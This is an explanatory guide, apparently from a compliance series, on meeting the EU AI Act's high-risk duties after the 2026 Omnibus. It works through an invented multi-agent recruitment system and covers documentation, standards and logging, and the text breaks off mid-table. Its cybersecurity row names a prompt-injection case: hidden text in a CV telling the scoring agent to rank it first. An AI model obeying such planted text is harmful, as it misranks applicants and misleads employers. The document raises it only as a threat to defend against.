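# Meeting the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements with audit logs and independent evaluation

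## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems, and from when

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act regulates AI according to its use. It bans a short list of practices, places conditions on high-risk systems, imposes disclosure rules on systems such as chatbots and image generators, and leaves most other software unregulated. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems in the EU only if the systems meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy.

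In July 2026, before the high-risk requirements had begun to apply, the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the high-risk requirements and changed many related details.

Most of the duties fall on either the provider or the deployer of an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A vendor in Boston is a provider under the Act if it sells in the EU, and the Act also applies to companies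 outside the EU when their system's output is used inside it.

### Two routes to high-risk status

A system becomes high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because of the job it does.

The product route to high-risk status, set out in Article 6(1), has two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. The product law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before it goes on sale. The Omnibus narrowed this route. Software that only assists users, tunes performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Act also almost entirely stops applying directly to machinery, whose AI requirements will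 come through the EU's machinery regulation instead. For the remaining products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the Act does, so that overlapping requirements can be removed.

A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. The definition of that term covers the provider's promotional materials and sales statements as well as its instructions and technical documentation, so marketing claims can bring a product under Annex III.

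Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out again. The exemption covers a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. To use it, the provider has to show that the system does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
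- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or swaying the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it fits one of the four exemptions. The Act uses EU data protection law's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work.

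The recitals in the signed text of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirm that a provider relying on the Article 6(3) exemption must still document its assessment before the system goes on the market, and that national authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, although the Omnibus shortened the form.

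### The recruitment example

To illustrate the duties with an invented example, suppose a provider sells employers a recruitment system built from several agents. Agents are software components that run on an AI model and choose their own steps towards a goal. A parsing agent extracts the qualifications and work history from each application, a scoring agent ranks the applicants, and a checking agent reviews the scores. A rule gate, which is fixed code rather than an agent, then blocks outcomes that the provider has forbidden. A recruiter makes the final decision. One employer runs 40,000 applications a year through the system, which logs 12 events for each, or 480,000 events a year.

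This system is high-risk because point 4 of Annex III covers AI intended for recruitment or selection, including analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Article 6(3) exemption for preparatory work does not apply, even though a recruiter has the final say. The scoring agent uses personal data to evaluate how well each applicant would do the job, which is profiling, and systems that profile people are excluded from the exemption.

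The parsing agent might well escape high-risk classification if it were sold alone, because the Act's recitals give converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. It has no separate status inside this product, because the vendor sells one system with one intended purpose. The vendor has to show that the whole system complies, including the parsing agent, the checking agent and the rule gate.

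The vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer, but under Article 25 the employer becomes a provider itself if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. The European Parliament and Council have now specified that the original provider must then give the new provider adequate technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it had clearly ruled out any change of its system into a high-risk one.

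Similarly, if the recruitment vendor builds its agents on another company's language model, the two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the model's supplier will give, so that the vendor can meet its own duties.

### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The requirements for the system itself are in seven articles.

| Article | What it requires | Who carries the duty |
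|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Provider |
| 10. Data governance | Use relevant, representative data and look for bias in it | Provider; the deployer answers for input data it controls |
| 11. Technical documentation | Write the Annex IV file before sale and keep it current | Provider |
| 12. Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Provider; the deployer keeps the logs it controls |
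| 13. Transparency | Give deployers usable instructions and interpretable output | Provider; the deployer follows the instructions |
| 14. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Provider; the deployer assigns competent people |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and hold it | Provider; the deployer monitors the system in use |

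The provider comes first in every row because Article 16 makes it responsible for the system's compliance with all seven requirements. The deployer's duties come from Article 26, which includes some that are not in the table. The employer has to tell all 40,000 applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. If it also uses such a system on its existing staff, it has to inform them and their representatives beforehand. An ordinary private employer does not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which applies mainly to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services.

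Checking whether a recruitment system's ranking disadvantages applicants of one ethnic origin requires data on ethnic origin, and EU data protection law restricts its use. The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems a narrow permission to process such data in order to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers, so employers can now run the check on their own applicants. Whoever runs the check may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice, and must delete it after correcting the bias. The article explicitly leaves the check optional for deployers.

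The provider of this system may carry out the conformity assessment itself. Among Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

### Fines

Under Article 99(4), a provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Several papers on compliance wrongly give 7% as the figure for high-risk systems. The ceiling of EUR 35 million or 7% applies to prohibited practices under Article 5.

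For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine was already the lower of the two amounts. The European Parliament and Council have extended that rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the usual definition of a medium-sized business, except in the case of fines for prohibited practices. For a software vendor with 400 staff and a turnover of EUR 80 million, the maximum was EUR 15 million before July 2026 and is now EUR 2.4 million, which is three per cent of its turnover. The Omnibus also extended these fines to breaches of the two cooperation duties in Article 25, so a model supplier that refuses to agree terms with the recruitment vendor now risks a fine itself.

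National market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcing. The one exception that could apply to a recruitment product is when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. In that case, the AI Office in the European Commission supervises the provider.

### When the requirements start to apply

The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026. The *Official Journal*, in which EU law appears, published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, on 27 July. Secondary accounts do not always agree on the dates, and anything that still gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk requirements is out of date. Article 113 now sets these:

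| Type of high-risk system | Earlier date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements in the table of seven articles, and the duties of providers and deployers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the new deadlines first among eight changes for companies to prioritise. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes employment among the uses that benefit from the postponement, and warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause.

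The AI Act's prohibitions, including a ban on AI that infers emotions in the workplace, have applied since 2 February 2025. The AI literacy duty has applied since the same date, though the Omnibus softened it. An employer whose recruiters use the system today must take measures to help them understand it, but does not have to guarantee that any of them reaches a given level of understanding.

### Systems already on the market

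Under Article 111(2), if a provider put a high-risk system on the market or into service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, neither the provider nor the deployer has any obligations under those rules.

The exemption applies to a system's type and model rather than only to units already sold. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that if a single unit was lawfully on the market before the date, the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification. If the recruitment vendor makes its first sale in October 2027, it can sign up new employers in 2028 and beyond without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't change the design.

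The design of this kind of product is hard to leave unchanged, and the recitals are not quite consistent about how strict the condition is. One sentence requires that the design "remains unchanged", while another refers to "any significant change". The recitals of the original Act treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. But a system relying on Article 111(2) never had an initial conformity assessment, so the part of the test about what the provider foresaw cannot be applied. Replacing the model behind the scoring agent would very probably count as a significant change, since it changes who ranks above whom, but redesigning the login page would not. Rewording an instruction to the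 scoring agent falls somewhere between the two, and a vendor that does so every month should not count on keeping the exemption.

If a system is meant for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed the design. A city council that hires through the recruitment system falls under this rule.

### Harmonised standards

The requirements are general. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number, and Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't limit how many cases one recruiter may handle in an hour. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail.

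The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to produce a standard, which their committees write. It then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the *Official Journal*. According to its *General FAQ* on the Act, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the legal provisions.

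A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the Official Journal. If a provider follows the standard, its system is then presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use one must make its own case that what it did was enough.

The standards are very late. The Commission's first request, in 2023, set a deadline of April 2025. That month, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC expected to finish in 2026. At a meeting in November 2025, the Commission pressed their joint committee on AI for the standards, which CEN-CENELEC's own *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue".

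The first one, EN 18286 on quality management systems for providers, arrived in the summer of 2026. CEN-CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. That was ten weeks after the requirements for recruitment systems would have started under the original timetable.

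EN 18286 covers how the provider runs its organisation, the subject of Article 17, so it does little to prove that the recruitment system itself complies. The standards that apply most directly to the system were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's national standards portal. The joint committee had published 18 documents of all kinds and had 35 in development. The unfinished ones included the drafts on risk management (prEN 18228), logging, transparency and human oversight (the three parts of prEN 18229), cybersecurity (prEN 18282), bias (prEN 18283) and datasets (prEN 18284). The European draft on evaluating accuracy dealt with computer vision, so it doesn't help with a system that reads CVs. An international draft on evaluating language-processing systems, ISO/IEC 23282, was more relevant but also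 unfinished.

The standards process has been criticised for secrecy as well as lateness. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published by the European Ombudsman on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organisations develop the standards. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration in the EU institutions but cannot compel them to act. The issue is still sensitive, because committees outside the legislature are writing the standards that will settle, in practice, how much logging or oversight is enough.

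### The dispute over the delay

The European Parliament and Council say in the recitals that they postponed the requirements because these standards and the guidance were late, and because member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs. This implies that the requirements were sound but companies lacked the means to meet them. The Parliament and Council considered that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised the cost of compliance without justification.

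Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, disagrees about what needed fixing. Vera Lúcia Raposo holds that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and finds the changes "more cosmetic than real": Brussels merely bought itself time. (Raposo counts seventeen months of it for Annex III systems; from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 is sixteen.)

Raposo's description of the changes as "cosmetic" is largely right for the recruitment vendor. The amending regulation does not change Articles 9, 12, 13, 14 and 15. Article 10 gets little more than a new cross-reference, and Article 11, which already let small and medium-sized companies write their documentation in a simplified form, now lets small mid-caps do the same. Other companies gained more than "cosmetic" suggests. Machinery makers have moved to a different law, makers of other Annex I products may be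 freed from overlapping duties, and small mid-caps face much lower fines.

The extra time may not solve the problem that the legislators named. Article 113 has no provision for moving the new dates if the standards are late again. Under the recitals, the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time", but its guidance on post-market monitoring, the provider's tracking of a system in use, is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the recruitment vendor must comply. If the standards on logging and oversight reach the *Official Journal* only that autumn, providers will be in roughly the same position as in the summer of 2026. Job applicants will have gone sixteen months longer without the protections. A vendor that waits for the final standards before designing its logs is relying on a timetable that has already slipped by more than a year.

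## Writing the technical documentation and the instructions for use

A provider can start writing its documentation before the standards are published, because the Act lists what the documents must contain. The recruitment vendor's two main documents are the technical documentation (Article 11), which shows authorities how the system meets the requirements, and the instructions for use (Article 13), which explain to the employer how to run it.

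In the self-assessment procedure for recruitment systems, the vendor judges from its own technical documentation whether the system complies. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the first sale. If the documentation is wrong, the declaration of conformity will probably be wrong too.

### Annex IV, item by item

Annex IV, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in full, lists nine items that the technical documentation must cover as far as they apply. Much of its wording suits a company that trains its own model. It does not mention prompts or agents, but both fall under its broader headings.

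Item 1 is a general description of the system: its purpose, its version and relation to earlier versions, the software it depends on, the other systems it exchanges data with, the forms in which the provider sells it, and the user interface. For the recruitment system, this includes the exact version of the language model behind each agent and the connection to the employer's applicant database. Model suppliers often offer a name that always points to their newest model. A vendor that uses such a name cannot complete item 1 truthfully, because the model may change at any time, so it should use a dated version instead.

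Item 2, on how the system works and how the provider developed it, is the longest.

| Part of item 2 | What the recruitment vendor writes down |
|---|---|
| (a) Development, including third-party models and tools | The model each agent runs on, how the vendor adapted it, and every tool an agent can call, such as a file converter |
| (b) Logic, design choices and assumptions | Each agent's prompt, the scoring criteria, the rules in the gate, and the reasons for them |
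| (c) Architecture | What each agent passes to the next, and in what form |
| (d) Data | Where the vendor's CVs and job descriptions came from and who labelled them, plus what the supplier discloses about the model's training data |
| (e) Human oversight | What a recruiter needs to see in order to disagree with a score |
| (f) Planned changes | Changes the vendor already intends to make, and how the system will stay compliant after them |
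| (g) Testing | Test data, metrics, possible discriminatory effects, and test reports with a date and signature |
| (h) Cybersecurity | Defences against, for example, hidden text in a CV that tells the scoring agent to rank it first |

Part (b) includes what the system "is designed to optimise for". In a conventional model that is a mathematical objective, but in the recruitment system it is a few sentences of English in the scoring agent's prompt, and the vendor can hardly describe the objective without quoting them. The vendor also has to explain its assumptions about people. If the prompt favours recent experience, the vendor should explain in the file why it does and how that affects applicants returning from parental leave.

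Part (c) covers the links between agents. A checking agent that receives only the score and the scoring agent's reasons cannot detect that the parsing agent dropped a job from the CV, but it can if it also receives the original CV. Both designs use the same models, so a list of components would not show the difference.

Part (f) deserves careful drafting because it can help the provider avoid a new conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but a change that the provider planned in the first one does not count as substantial. A vendor that expects to move the scoring agent to a newer model can describe the move in advance, with the tests that the new model must pass. A statement that models may change would probably not be enough, since Annex IV requires a detailed description.

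Item 3 covers the system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for particular groups, and the harm it could foreseeably cause. Item 4 requires the vendor to justify its performance metrics. If the vendor reports how often the scoring agent agrees with past recruiters, it has to explain why that is a good measure when those recruiters may have been biased. Item 5 is a detailed description of the risk management system, and item 6 is a history of the changes the provider has made.

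Under item 7, the vendor lists the harmonised standards it has applied. Where there are none, it describes its own solutions in detail. Because the standards on logging, oversight and accuracy are unfinished, the vendor has to do this for nearly every requirement in Articles 9 to 15. Item 8 is a copy of the declaration of conformity, in which the vendor takes sole responsibility for the system's compliance and states that the system complies with EU data protection law. Item 9 is the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

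### Ten years, and a form for smaller firms

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. A vendor that makes its first sale in December 2027 must keep them until December 2037. Each member state sets rules for what happens to these documents if a provider goes bankrupt or closes before then. Article 18 does not mention superseded versions of the technical documentation, but the vendor should keep those too, because an authority investigating a rejection from 2029 will need the version that applied at the time.

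Under Article 11, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a smaller company that chooses to simplify its documentation must use the Commission's form rather than its own short version. The documentation must still cover all nine items. Notified bodies have to accept the form, but this does little for the recruitment vendor, whose file would go to a market surveillance authority, if to anyone. An authority could hardly reject a form that the law prescribes, but it can still require the vendor to demonstrate that the system complies.

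### The instructions for use

Article 13 requires the instructions to be concise, complete, correct and clear. The first two conflict, since the list of compulsory contents is long.

The vendor's instructions must include the tested level of accuracy that the employer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could lower it. If the parsing agent loses text from two-column CVs, the vendor must disclose that in the instructions. The instructions must also cover risks from foreseeable misuse, such as an employer automatically rejecting everyone below a certain score. Where appropriate, they must include the system's performance for specific groups and specifications for the input data it needs.

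The employer must also be able to interpret the output. A score of 72 might mean that an applicant meets 72% of the listed criteria or that the applicant ranks above 72% of the others, and a recruiter who confuses the two will misjudge people. The instructions describe the oversight measures that the vendor has built in and those that it expects the employer to take. They also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. For the recruitment system, this includes a key to the 12 events, so that the employer can tell which one means that the checking agent disagreed with a score. The rest of the instructions cover contact details, planned changes, computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance.

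Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to monitor the system based on them. If the vendor writes that a recruiter must read the original CV of every applicant the checking agent has flagged, the employer must arrange this. The employer's duty is vague if the vendor writes only that recruiters should use their judgement. Employers also need the instructions for any data protection impact assessment that EU data protection law requires of them.

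### What applicants are owed

Under Article 26(11), the employer must tell applicants about the system, and a short notice on the application form could meet that duty. Neither the technical documentation nor the instructions for use is written for applicants.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from a deployer that has made a decision about them based on the output of an Annex III system. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant might learn that the scoring agent placed them 212th out of 300, that a missing certificate counted heavily, and that the recruiter read only the first 50 applications. Article 86 does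 not entitle them to the prompt, the test reports or the technical documentation.

The employer owes this explanation but depends on the vendor for much of its content. The vendor in turn depends on the company that supplies the language model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) argue that missing information at the top of this chain weakens the employer's oversight and, in the end, the applicant's position.

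### The quality management system

In addition to documenting the product, the provider must have a quality management system under Article 17, which describes how the company works. It consists of written policies, procedures and instructions on 13 subjects, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of management and staff. Two of the subjects, record-keeping and the handling of modifications, largely determine whether the technical documentation stays accurate, because someone has to be responsible for updating it when, for example, an engineer edits a prompt.

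The size of the company determines how elaborate the system must be. The amending regulation's recitals also extend a simplified version, previously reserved for microenterprises, to all small and medium-sized enterprises. They do not mention small mid-caps, although the European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which predates the regulation's adoption, describes plans for guidance on simplification for both groups. A vendor with 400 staff therefore cannot be sure of qualifying for the simplified version.

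EN 18286 sets out a procedure for meeting Article 17. In the October 2025 draft, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), "quality" means compliance with the Act, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations. The provider first lists the systems that its quality management covers and the legal requirements that apply to them. For each requirement on the system itself, it then chooses whether to show compliance through a harmonised standard cited in the *Official Journal*, a common specification (technical rules that the Commission can adopt if standards fail to appear), another standard, or its own technical solution. Other clauses cover product documentation, suppliers, changes to the system and monitoring after sale. An annex gives guidance on consulting affected people, who for this vendor would include job applicants, about fundamental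 rights.

Authorities will very likely accept EN 18286 as a route to compliance with Article 17, although the legal basis is slightly odd. Article 40 grants a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 9 to 15, but Article 17 is in Section 3. A sentence that the Omnibus added to Article 40 refers to a presumption for both sections, so the legislators seem to assume that a quality management standard can confer one. EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), a notice from Estonia's standards body, also presents the standard as a route to compliance with Article 17 in particular.

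Some vendors already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised European standard. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) also points out that ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for processes without specifying how to verify compliance with the Act. A certificate is still useful evidence of orderly management, and the draft of EN 18286 includes a comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 that helps a certified vendor see what it can reuse.

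### From requirements to checks

An assessor still has to decide what to check. To help with this, Buscemi and colleagues group the Act's obligations under 11 requirements. Seven, including human oversight, robustness and transparency, come from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a Commission expert group wrote before the Act. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping.

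The mapping breaks each requirement into smaller parts and gives at least one method to verify each part. A method is either a control, such as confirming that a procedure or document exists, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. Each method has one or more targets: the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

The automotive case is an AI system that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles made by Scania, the Swedish manufacturer. The researchers explain what each method in the mapping means for this system. Some entries report completed work, such as tests with synthetic attacks. Others, including most of those on technical documentation, are instructions for work to be done. The case shows that engineers can apply the mapping to a real product, but not that the product complies or that two assessors would reach the same verdict. Most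 of the Act does not apply directly to vehicles, which come under type-approval laws, so Scania may never have to meet these requirements in this form.

Two rows of the mapping are particularly useful for the recruitment system. The first requires architecture and design specifications that the reader can trace to risks and requirements. For Scania, this means documenting how data flows from captured network traffic to the final alert. The recruitment vendor would likewise document the path from application to recruiter and attach risks to each link. One risk between the parsing agent and the scoring agent is that a career break turns into missing data and lowers the score. The entry would name that risk, the requirement it affects (accuracy, under Article 15) and the safeguard (the checking agent also reads the original CV). The mapping assigns this row to "data" and "model", but an assessor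 should not take those labels too literally, because much of the risk in a system with several agents is in the links between them.

The other row requires version control that makes past states of the system traceable and reproducible. The vendor could give every release a number that identifies the exact models and prompts of the three agents, the tools and the gate's rules, and record that number in each log event. If the vendor changes the scoring prompt once a month, each release handles about 3,300 of the employer's 40,000 yearly applications, and the vendor can tell which release scored a given applicant. Reproducing the score is harder, because language models can give different answers to the same input and suppliers eventually retire old model versions.

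The mapping wrongly cites Article 18 as the rule on keeping automatically generated logs. The correct rule is Article 19, which requires providers to keep them for at least six months. A vendor that applied Article 18's ten-year period to the recruitment logs would end up holding 4.8 million events about job applicants from this one employer, and would have trouble justifying that under data protection law.

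### When the vendor buys in the model

Punzi and colleagues at three universities in Pisa worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions for recruitment systems. Their imagined provider uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists, without training the model further. They examine what evidence this provider could offer if the model is closed, meaning that its developer keeps the internals secret, and what more it could offer if the model is open.

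| Question for the provider | Possible evidence with any model | Extra evidence with an open model |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system aim for when it scores, and can the provider see the whole computation? | The supplier's summary of the model; reasons for the chosen metrics | The scoring algorithm |
| Which features of applicants does the provider assume predict job performance? | Prompts; expert opinion; tests that remove parts of a CV and compare scores | Analysis of which features matter most to the model |
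| What helps recruiters interpret a score? | Interpretation methods applied to the system's output | Methods applied to the model's internal representations |
| Could a third party's failure or update cause errors? | Version control; fallback plans; monitoring for unusual output | Tests that catch deterioration after the model changes |

The first question is the hardest for the recruitment vendor. The vendor knows what is in its prompt, but it cannot see how the model turns a CV and that prompt into a score. Asking the scoring agent for an explanation does not solve this, because the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe what drove the score.

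The Act limits what the vendor can find out about a general-purpose model it builds on. Annex XI requires the model's supplier to document details such as training methods and the reasons for design choices, but only for the AI Office and national authorities. Companies that build on the model get the shorter list of information in Annex XII. An authority may therefore know more about the model inside the recruitment system than the vendor that has to answer for the system. Punzi and colleagues find that the EU's voluntary code of practice for model suppliers leaves this gap largely open. A written agreement with the supplier could narrow it.

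Open and closed models differ less sharply than the table suggests. Open models are also hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge, and a vendor can still test a closed model without access to its internals. It can rerun its own tests whenever the version changes, and it can remove graduation years from a few hundred CVs to see whether the ranking changes, which would reveal a possible age effect. But these tests find only the effects that somebody thought to look for. The technical documentation should record what the supplier would not disclose and which tests the vendor ran instead.

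The researchers have not yet evaluated their questions with users. At least one question is already out of date because it refers to Article 10(5) on sensitive data, which the Omnibus replaced with Article 4a.

### How documentation fails

The most common risk is probably that the file becomes outdated. Article 11 requires the provider to keep it up to date, but editing a prompt takes a minute and updating the file takes much longer. Suppose the vendor changes the scoring prompt at the start of every month but updates the file only once a quarter, with the first change. About 6,700 of the employer's 10,000 applications that quarter then go through a prompt that the file does not describe. The vendor can prevent this by automatically generating the lists of models, prompts and rules from each release, and by delaying any release until its file is updated.

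A technical file can also be current but describe only the language model, and a good model can be part of a badly designed system. The supplier's summary of its model, with benchmark results, is the easiest material to collect, but it doesn't cover what the parsing agent leaves out, whether the checking agent sees the original CV, or which outcomes the rule gate blocks.

Finally, some claims cannot be tested against any record. For example, "Recruiters carefully review every recommendation" cannot be tested if the log shows only that somebody clicked "reject". The vendor could instead write that a recruiter opens the original CV before rejecting any applicant the checking agent has flagged. If the system records the time of each flag, CV opening and rejection, the employer or an authority can count how many flagged applicants were rejected without a recruiter first opening their CV.

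## Deciding what to log, how long to keep it and how to use it

The vendor has to choose what to log before the first application arrives. If the system doesn't record each time a recruiter opens a CV, nobody can check later whether recruiters opened the CVs of flagged applicants.

### Article 12, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the whole rule in three short paragraphs.

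Under Article 12(1), a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The vendor must build in this capability, while Articles 19 and 26(6) cover keeping the logs. Notes that recruiters type up afterwards do not count, because the recording must be automatic. A vendor that logs only during a pilot fails the lifetime condition.

Paragraph 2 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. The system must be able to record events relevant to:

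- identifying situations that may lead to the system presenting a risk or to a substantial modification;
- the provider's post-market monitoring under Article 72;
- the deployer's own monitoring under Article 26(5).

"Risk" here means a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In recruitment the main danger is discrimination.

An easy way to turn these purposes into a list of events is to write down the questions people will ask later. To spot a risk, the vendor needs to know whether the parsing agent dropped part of a CV, so the system must record what the agent extracted. To spot a substantial modification, the vendor needs to know which models and prompts produced a score. For post-market monitoring, the vendor needs figures it can compare across months and employers, such as how often the checking agent disagrees with a score. The employer needs to see which applicants the checking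 agent flagged and what its recruiters did about them.

Paragraph 3 sets a fixed minimum only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The minimum doesn't cover input that produced no match, so it doesn't require police to log every passer-by.

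There is no such list for a recruitment system. The vendor decides which events are relevant, and an authority may disagree after something has gone wrong. The vendor's best protection is to explain in the technical documentation why it logs each event and why it leaves others out.

### What the draft standards add

Two unfinished standards should narrow this discretion. The European one is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part, prEN 18229-1, covers logging under Article 12. It refers to the second, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. The international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one connects it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this division to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which the international and European bodies avoid developing the same standard twice.

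Neither prEN 18229-1 nor ISO/IEC 24970 gives a presumption of conformity yet. National standards bodies began reviewing prEN 18229-1 on 28 May 2026, and its listed publication date is 30 May 2027. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. The German project entry for CEN's version refers to ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that ISO has published the international text or soon will, but the entry still lists the European version as a final draft. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took three months from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, prEN 18229-1, the European logging standard, would take effect around the start of September 2027, three months before recruitment systems must comply.

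The text may not change much before then. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut that lets a draft skip the final vote if the national bodies approve it at the review stage, with their comments held over for the next version. National standards bodies and authorised distributors sell the draft of prEN 18229-1, but its contents list and opening pages are free and show how it organises the choice of events to log.

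The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. In the recruitment system, a recruiter's failure to open a flagged applicant's CV before rejecting them therefore counts as an event. The draft takes traceability under Article 12 to mean that an authority or the provider must be able to verify from the logs that the system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose.

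CEN-CENELEC's contents list groups the events to log much as Article 12 does: events that help to analyse hazardous situations, signs of a substantial modification, events for post-market monitoring, and events that help the deployer. A hazardous situation exposes people to a possible source of harm. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the person never finds out. Few rejected applicants learn why a system ranked them low. The vendor would start from the hazardous situations in its risk management file and identify the events that would reveal each one. Another clause covers continual reassessment, so the list of events has to change as the vendor learns more.

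The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that CEN put out for review in November 2025 divides the choice of what to log into three risk-based decisions: which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which of the relevant ones it should log. It groups the triggers for logging by whether they come from normal operation (such as a user's request or a software error), automated monitoring (such as a check for bias or unusual input) or human oversight. The provider would have to justify its criteria in the technical documentation, and also specify what the system does if the log runs out of space.

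### Twelve events for each application

With these purposes in mind, the recruitment vendor could log the following events.

| Event | What the record contains | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Application received | Job, time, fingerprint of the CV file | Post-market monitoring |
| 2. File converted | Converter version, pages read, errors | Spotting risks |
| 3. Profile extracted | Jobs, dates and qualifications found; share of the CV's text left out | Spotting risks |
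| 4. Scoring requested | Criteria and profile sent to the scoring agent | Spotting risks |
| 5. Score returned | Score and stated reasons | Post-market monitoring |
| 6. Check requested | Everything sent to the checking agent | Spotting risks |
| 7. Check completed | Agreement or disagreement, with reasons | All three purposes |
| 8. Rule gate applied | Rules that the gate triggered, and the result | Spotting risks |
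| 9. Ranking displayed | Applicant's position, length of the list, recruiter | Employer's monitoring |
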